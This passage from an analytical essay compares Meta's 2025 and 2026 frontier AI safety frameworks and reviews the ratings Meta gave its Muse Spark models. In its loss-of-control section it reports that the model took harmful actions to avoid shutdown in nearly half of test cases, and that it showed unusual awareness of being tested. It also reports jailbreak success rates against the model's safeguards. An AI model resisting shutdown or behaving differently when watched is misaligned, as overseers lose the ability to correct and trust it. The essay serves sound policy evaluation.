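| Barrier rule | Can lower a critical rating to high | Absent | Tighter |
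| Response to high risk | "Do not release" | "Deploy with mitigations" | Small |
| Response to critical risk | "Stop development" | "Develop with mitigations" | Looser in part |
| Access to a critical model | A small number of experts | "Heightened access controls" | Looser |

Meta now mainly asks whether a model could "substantially contribute" to a threat scenario, which it defines as being a material factor in the outcome. This test handles the case of two equally dangerous models much better than the old one did, because each can be a material factor even though the attack would go ahead without it, just as each asbestos mine contributed to the worker's illness. It also closes the gap in the 2025 levels, because a model that would enable a scenario can now also be rated high. Meta doesn't say how large a contribution must be to count as material, so the test still depends heavily on judgement.

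Meta's critical level now uses "uniquely enable" only for deployment. A model is critical if its continued development could substantially contribute to a threat scenario, or if its deployment could uniquely enable one and Meta can't mitigate the risk in the planned context. Meta still defines a uniquely enabling model as an essential controlling factor, but it has removed the sentence about whether the scenario would occur without the model. An evaluator may therefore have more freedom to rate a model critical when a rival model exists, though Meta doesn't explain what "controlling" means if either model would be enough.

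Meta also widened the range of models it assesses. The 2025 glossary defined a frontier model as one that exceeded the most advanced models, although the introduction also included models that matched them. The 2026 definition includes a model that is likely to equal one Meta has already found could, without safeguards, contribute substantially to a catastrophe, so Meta can't exempt such a model for lacking new capabilities.

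The baselines are less consistent. An outcome now counts as net new if nobody could achieve it using existing tools without general-purpose AI. This prevents Meta from removing an outcome from its list once a rival's model makes it possible, which the 2025 wording might have allowed. Meta also changed all three cyber scenarios to compare against what is feasible "absent Frontier AI capabilities" instead of black-market prices. However, the definition of an uplift study hasn't changed. In the invented example, the weapon would stay on Meta's list, but a study of the sixth model could still compare 20% with 17% and find almost no uplift.

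Some of Meta's other tests, in cybersecurity and in biology and chemistry, limit this problem by comparing models with human experts, whose unaided skill doesn't rise whenever a competitor releases a model. Meta could fix most of the rest by adding a second control group, without AI, to each uplift study. That would cost more, but a large total effect would be much easier to detect than another small increase.

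The new responses sound more permissive than they are. "Deploy with mitigations" is much the same policy as in 2025, when Meta could already release a high-risk model once it had reduced the risk to moderate. Meta has also raised the standard for resuming work on a critical model. In 2025, it had to wait until it had "identified" adequate mitigations, but it now promises to define, implement and validate them first. It also concedes that the security a critical model needs is "functionally incompatible with continued active development", which amounts to a pause.

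Still, an explicit order to stop is easier to enforce than a pause that staff have to infer. The new framework also has two standards for continuing development. In its table of risk levels, Meta allows development if catastrophic risks are "within acceptable levels", which it doesn't define, but in the explanation below the table it requires safeguards that reduce the risk to moderate or lower. A manager could cite the first standard to keep training even if a colleague cited the second to argue for a pause.

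When Meta announced the 2026 framework, it described it as "more rigorous." That is fair for the contribution test, but Meta didn't mention in the announcement that it had removed "stop development."

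## How outcome thresholds differ from capability thresholds

Most developers define their thresholds by capability, so they must add safeguards once a model can do a certain thing. Meta also asks whether people could use that ability to cause a catastrophe on its list. The difference is smaller in practice than Meta suggested in 2025, because other developers also start from possible harms and Meta also relies on capability tests. But the extra question can change a model's rating, and it seems to have done so for Muse Spark, which Meta assessed in April 2026.

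### Risk, capability and contribution

A risk threshold in the strict sense limits how likely a harm of a given severity may be. In the UK nuclear industry, for example, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant-year and broadly acceptable below 1 in a million. For AI, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* suggests a limit on how many percentage points a model may add to the chance of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage. A capability threshold specifies an ability instead. Evaluators can test for an ability much more reliably than they can estimate a risk, but a capability threshold doesn't show how much risk the developer accepts.

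The paper recommends using a limit on risk to set the capability threshold. A developer chooses the limit, models how an AI model's abilities could lead to harm, and works out which ability would push the risk over the limit. That ability becomes the capability threshold, and the developer relies mainly on it when deciding what to do with a model.

Suppose a developer decides that a model must not add more than 1 percentage point to the yearly chance of a catastrophic cyberattack. Its threat modellers expect ten groups to attempt one each year, each with almost no chance of success unaided. The model may then add about 0.1 percentage points to each group's chance, and the developer sets its threshold at the test score where a model would give that much help. If the modellers had expected a hundred groups, the permitted gain would be a tenth as large. The threshold therefore depends heavily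 on a guess, but other people can see the guess and dispute it.

Meta's levels fit neither definition. Its outcomes roughly describe a severity of harm. A risk threshold would pair that severity with a likelihood, but Meta instead measures how much the model contributes. A model could be a material factor in an attack that remains extremely unlikely because hardly anyone would try it, while another could add more risk overall by making a small difference to each of a great many attempts. Meta does the threat modelling in the procedure above without first setting a limit on risk, so it can't show that it acts when the risk becomes intolerable.

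AI risks are hard to estimate, and *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* acknowledges that a numerical limit also gives a company an incentive to produce low estimates. It argues for a limit because staff would find it harder to persuade themselves afterwards that whatever risk they found was acceptable. It recommends that the number inform decisions without determining them, and Meta could use a number this way without changing the rest of its method.

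### What the other developers do

By 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had also started from potential harms, but they defined their thresholds as capabilities. The Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic used for most of that year required stronger safeguards once a model could significantly help people with basic technical training make and use weapons of mass destruction. Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework of February 2025 set "critical capability levels" at the minimum abilities a model would need to contribute to severe harm. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025 set a high level for models that could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a critical level for models that could open unprecedented new ones.

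OpenAI required safeguards before deployment at the high level, and also during development at the critical level. Meta divided its two levels in much the same way in 2026. OpenAI's criteria for choosing which risks to track also closely resemble Meta's four, which require a risk to be plausible, severe, net new, and instantaneous or irremediable. OpenAI also required the risk to be measurable, which Meta covers by requiring scenarios that evaluators can simulate. OpenAI published its criteria two months after Meta. Its test for "net new" already left out frontier AI, and Meta changed its test to do the same a year later.

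The companies differ mainly in when they consider catastrophes. A developer using a capability threshold does most of its threat modelling beforehand and acts when a model reaches the specified capability. Meta repeats part of the analysis for each model, which lets it account for barriers that still protect people. But this also means that Meta reconsiders what counts as dangerous when it has a finished model it wants to release.

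A rival's release doesn't affect whether a model crosses a pure capability threshold, because the model's abilities stay the same. In 2025, however, Anthropic and OpenAI both reserved the right to relax their safeguards if a competitor released a dangerous model without comparable safeguards. OpenAI promised to acknowledge such a change publicly. Meta could also end up with weaker safeguards, but without announcing a change, because the control group in its uplift studies may use existing AI models, so a rival's release could reduce the uplift measured for Meta's own model.

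Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) raised the same worry in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*. They found that several developers measured risk relative to competitors, and warned that this could weaken standards across the industry. They graded twelve companies' frameworks, including Meta's 2025 framework, against 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that combined the best practices of all twelve would have scored 54%.

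Every company scored below 25% for defining a risk tolerance, the maximum probability and severity of harm it would accept. Meta was therefore typical of the industry, including companies with capability thresholds, in not giving a number. Stelling and colleagues want developers to set a measurable sign of danger and a measurable standard that safeguards must meet once that sign appears. Their scores reflect written commitments, which a company may not follow in practice.

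### One model under three sets of rules

A model might match professional hackers on exercises but be unable to complete an attack on a company network, and rival developers might already offer similar models.

| Rule | What decides the rating | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Capability threshold set at expert hacking skill | Performance on the exercises | Stronger safeguards before release |
| Meta's 2025 framework | Uplift towards a threat scenario | High or moderate, depending on the control group |
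| Meta's 2026 framework | Harder, more realistic attacks | Provisionally high, then moderate if the model fails them |

Under the 2025 framework, Meta would have run deeper tests on the model because of its skill. It might then have kept the model in-house or published the weights, depending on whether the control group could use a rival's model. Under the 2026 rules for cybersecurity, the rating depends mainly on what the model does in the harder tests, so rivals' models matter much less.

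Suppose a later version completes the network attack without setting off any alarms, and rivals' models can do it too. The developer with the capability threshold would still require the same safeguards, unless it has a higher threshold for this capability. Under the 2025 framework, Meta would rate the model below critical because rivals' models can do the same, and might even rate it moderate. Under the 2026 framework, Meta would rate it high and could not deploy it without adequate mitigations.

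Moving from assessing capabilities to assessing scenarios is most useful for the earlier version. It avoids restricting users of a model that can't do much damage alone, though an attacker with a skilled colleague might make up for what the model lacks.

### Where Meta uses capability thresholds

METR counts Meta among the companies with capability thresholds, and the 2026 framework supports that classification. If a model scores below the 75% cut-off in every category of simple hacking exercises, Meta rules out an elevated risk from Cyber 1 and Cyber 2 without considering what attackers might do. The cut-off is a capability threshold, but Meta uses it only to rule out elevated risk, since a higher score just leads to more tests.

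Meta relies on capabilities even more for loss of control. Evaluators begin deeper tests when a model can consistently complete software tasks that would take a professional two hours or more. They then check, for instance, whether it can do the research work of a senior Meta engineer, or whether AI progress is accelerating substantially. As a rough test for acceleration, Meta suggests checking whether the model tops at least two of the latest benchmarks in each of several fields within six months of their publication. None of these tests requires evaluators to estimate an eventual harm.

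### How Meta rated Muse Spark

Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, dated 28 April 2026, shows how the company applied its new rules to a model about as capable as its rivals. Meta offered Muse Spark through its Meta AI assistant and kept the weights private.

| Domain | Before mitigations | After mitigations |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical and biological | High | Moderate or lower |
| Cybersecurity | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |
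| Loss of control | Moderate or lower | Moderate or lower |

In cybersecurity, Muse Spark was much like the imagined model. It solved 79% of the exercises in Cybench, a public set of 40 hacking challenges, within ten attempts. On the forensics challenges, it succeeded 84.4% of the time on a single attempt, so its ten-attempt rate must have been above Meta's 75% cut-off. The rating therefore depended on the harder tests. The testing firm Irregular ran ten scenarios that required chaining several stages of an attack across a network, and the model completed none of them in 20 runs each.

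The moderate rating is reasonable but open to dispute. Muse Spark solved 19 of Irregular's 27 challenges that test a single attack skill, and Meta concedes that reliable help with individual stages could benefit attackers who manage the rest themselves. One of the harder tests for Cyber 1 in Meta's 2026 framework is automating a single stage that currently holds attackers back. Whether the 19 solved challenges included such a stage is therefore more relevant to the rating than the overall solve rate.

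For Cyber 2, the model succeeded on 43.5% of CyberGym tasks, in which an agent must trigger flaws in real open-source software using descriptions of them. That is serious ability, but triggering a described flaw is easier than finding and exploiting an unknown one.

Cyber 3 is the clearest example of reasoning from an outcome. In simulated scam conversations, Muse Spark scored 57.3 out of 100, slightly above the best open-weight model compared, which scored 54. Charlemagne Labs, which developed the test, also analysed the costs and working methods of real scams and found that AI could help scammers more at other stages, such as automated hacking. Meta concluded that slightly more persuasive conversation would not expand scams enough to cause a catastrophe. A threshold on persuasive skill alone would not have accounted for how little that skill would expand scams, although Meta's conclusion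 depends on the quality of the cost analysis.

#### The chemical and biological rating

Meta began with tests of scientific knowledge and laboratory problem-solving. Muse Spark did well on these, sometimes scoring well above human experts, but Meta recognised that such scores don't establish what someone could do in the real world. It therefore worked with Faculty, an AI company, to write 44 tasks about obstacles that would otherwise stop an attacker, and scored the answers against experts' marking schemes. An answer counted as "possibly enabling" if it earned at least half the points.

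| Type of task | Muse Spark | Best open-weight model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 10 of 15 | 8 of 15 |
| Biological threats | 8 of 16 | 9 of 16 |
| Planning and carrying out an attack | 12 of 13 | 12 of 13 |

The scores could be too low or too high. Muse Spark had no internet access or other tools, so it might do better in real use. But Meta left "critical failures" out of the results because experts disagreed about how to define them, so an answer could score well despite a mistake that would ruin the attempt. A separate group of experts reviewed some of the tasks and answers and agreed that the unprotected model could lower barriers for attackers. Meta rated the model high because it could not rule out a substantial contribution, which is a more cautious standard than requiring proof of one.

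The result also shows why the 2026 contribution test matters. Attackers could already use an open-weight model that performed about as well, so Meta might have rated Muse Spark moderate under the 2025 framework.

To reduce the risk, Meta combined refusals with monitoring of users' behaviour over time. Its assistant refused 98% of harmful requests in BioTIER, well above the 80% that Meta gives as an example of an adequate rate, and more than 90% under each of five standard attacks on its safeguards. But those attacks used fixed templates, and in a separate test of prohibited requests in general, attackers that adapted over several turns got past the bare model's safeguards 44.6% of the time. The monitoring has to make up for some of that weakness, and Meta keeps the details secret so that attackers can't work around it.

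Meta postponed a full assessment of CB 3, the development of novel biological weapons, although it believed Muse Spark might pose similar risks in that area. It considered the other two outcomes more relevant to a model without an API, the interface outside developers use to connect their own software. A threshold based only on the model's abilities would leave less room to postpone the assessment on those grounds.

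#### The loss-of-control rating

Meta compared Muse Spark with numerical reference points for loss of control. It looked for a success rate of about 50% on software tasks that take people more than an hour, and for medals in 60% of a set of machine-learning competitions. Muse Spark succeeded on 42.9% of the tasks and won medals in 15.8% of the competitions. Meta says such figures inform its ratings but don't automatically determine them.

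In one of Meta's behavioural tests, AI agents could take harmful actions, for instance to avoid being shut down. Muse Spark did so in 47.7% of cases, while OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 did so in none. Meta's framework gives 50% as an example of the highest acceptable rate, and applies this limit only to models that have reached certain abilities. It is hard to see what estimate of harm would justify a limit that high.

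Any threshold also depends on the model behaving normally during tests. Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, found that Muse Spark showed more awareness of being tested than any model it had examined before. Meta followed up and found that this awareness affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of which tested for dangerous capabilities.

### Later Muse models

In June 2026 Meta added a version of Muse Spark that uses several AI agents to reason for longer about hard problems. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026) gave it the same ratings as the original model, but Meta did not repeat the tests in which agents carry out cyberattacks. Users could reach the new version only through a chat window, without the tools for such attacks, and Meta had already found that the original fell short of high risk with those tools. Meta also judged that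 the new set-up would not help attackers much for the same amount of computation.

Meta relied on the limits of its public chat window to rule out some scenarios for both customer misuse and loss of control. This is a sensible use of the outcomes-led method for misuse, but it is less convincing for loss of control. In its 2026 framework, Meta says that loss of control may be about as likely with any kind of deployment, including use by its own staff. The chat window's limits don't necessarily apply to staff.

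Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (July 2026), which covers the next update, again found high risk before mitigations, though not for loss of control, and moderate or lower risk in every domain afterwards.

For an open-weight release, Meta now promises to estimate how capable others could make the model by training it further in dangerous subjects. Meta released the weights of Muse Glimmer in August 2026 and rated the model's chemical and biological risk as moderate or lower in the model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*.

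Meta also promised an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2, according to Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2*. That could be a much harder case, because Meta lowered the original Muse Spark's risk from high partly with filters and monitoring on its own service. If version 1.2 is at least as capable in chemistry and biology, Meta will need safeguards that survive further training by other people, or good evidence that other barriers would still stop an attacker.
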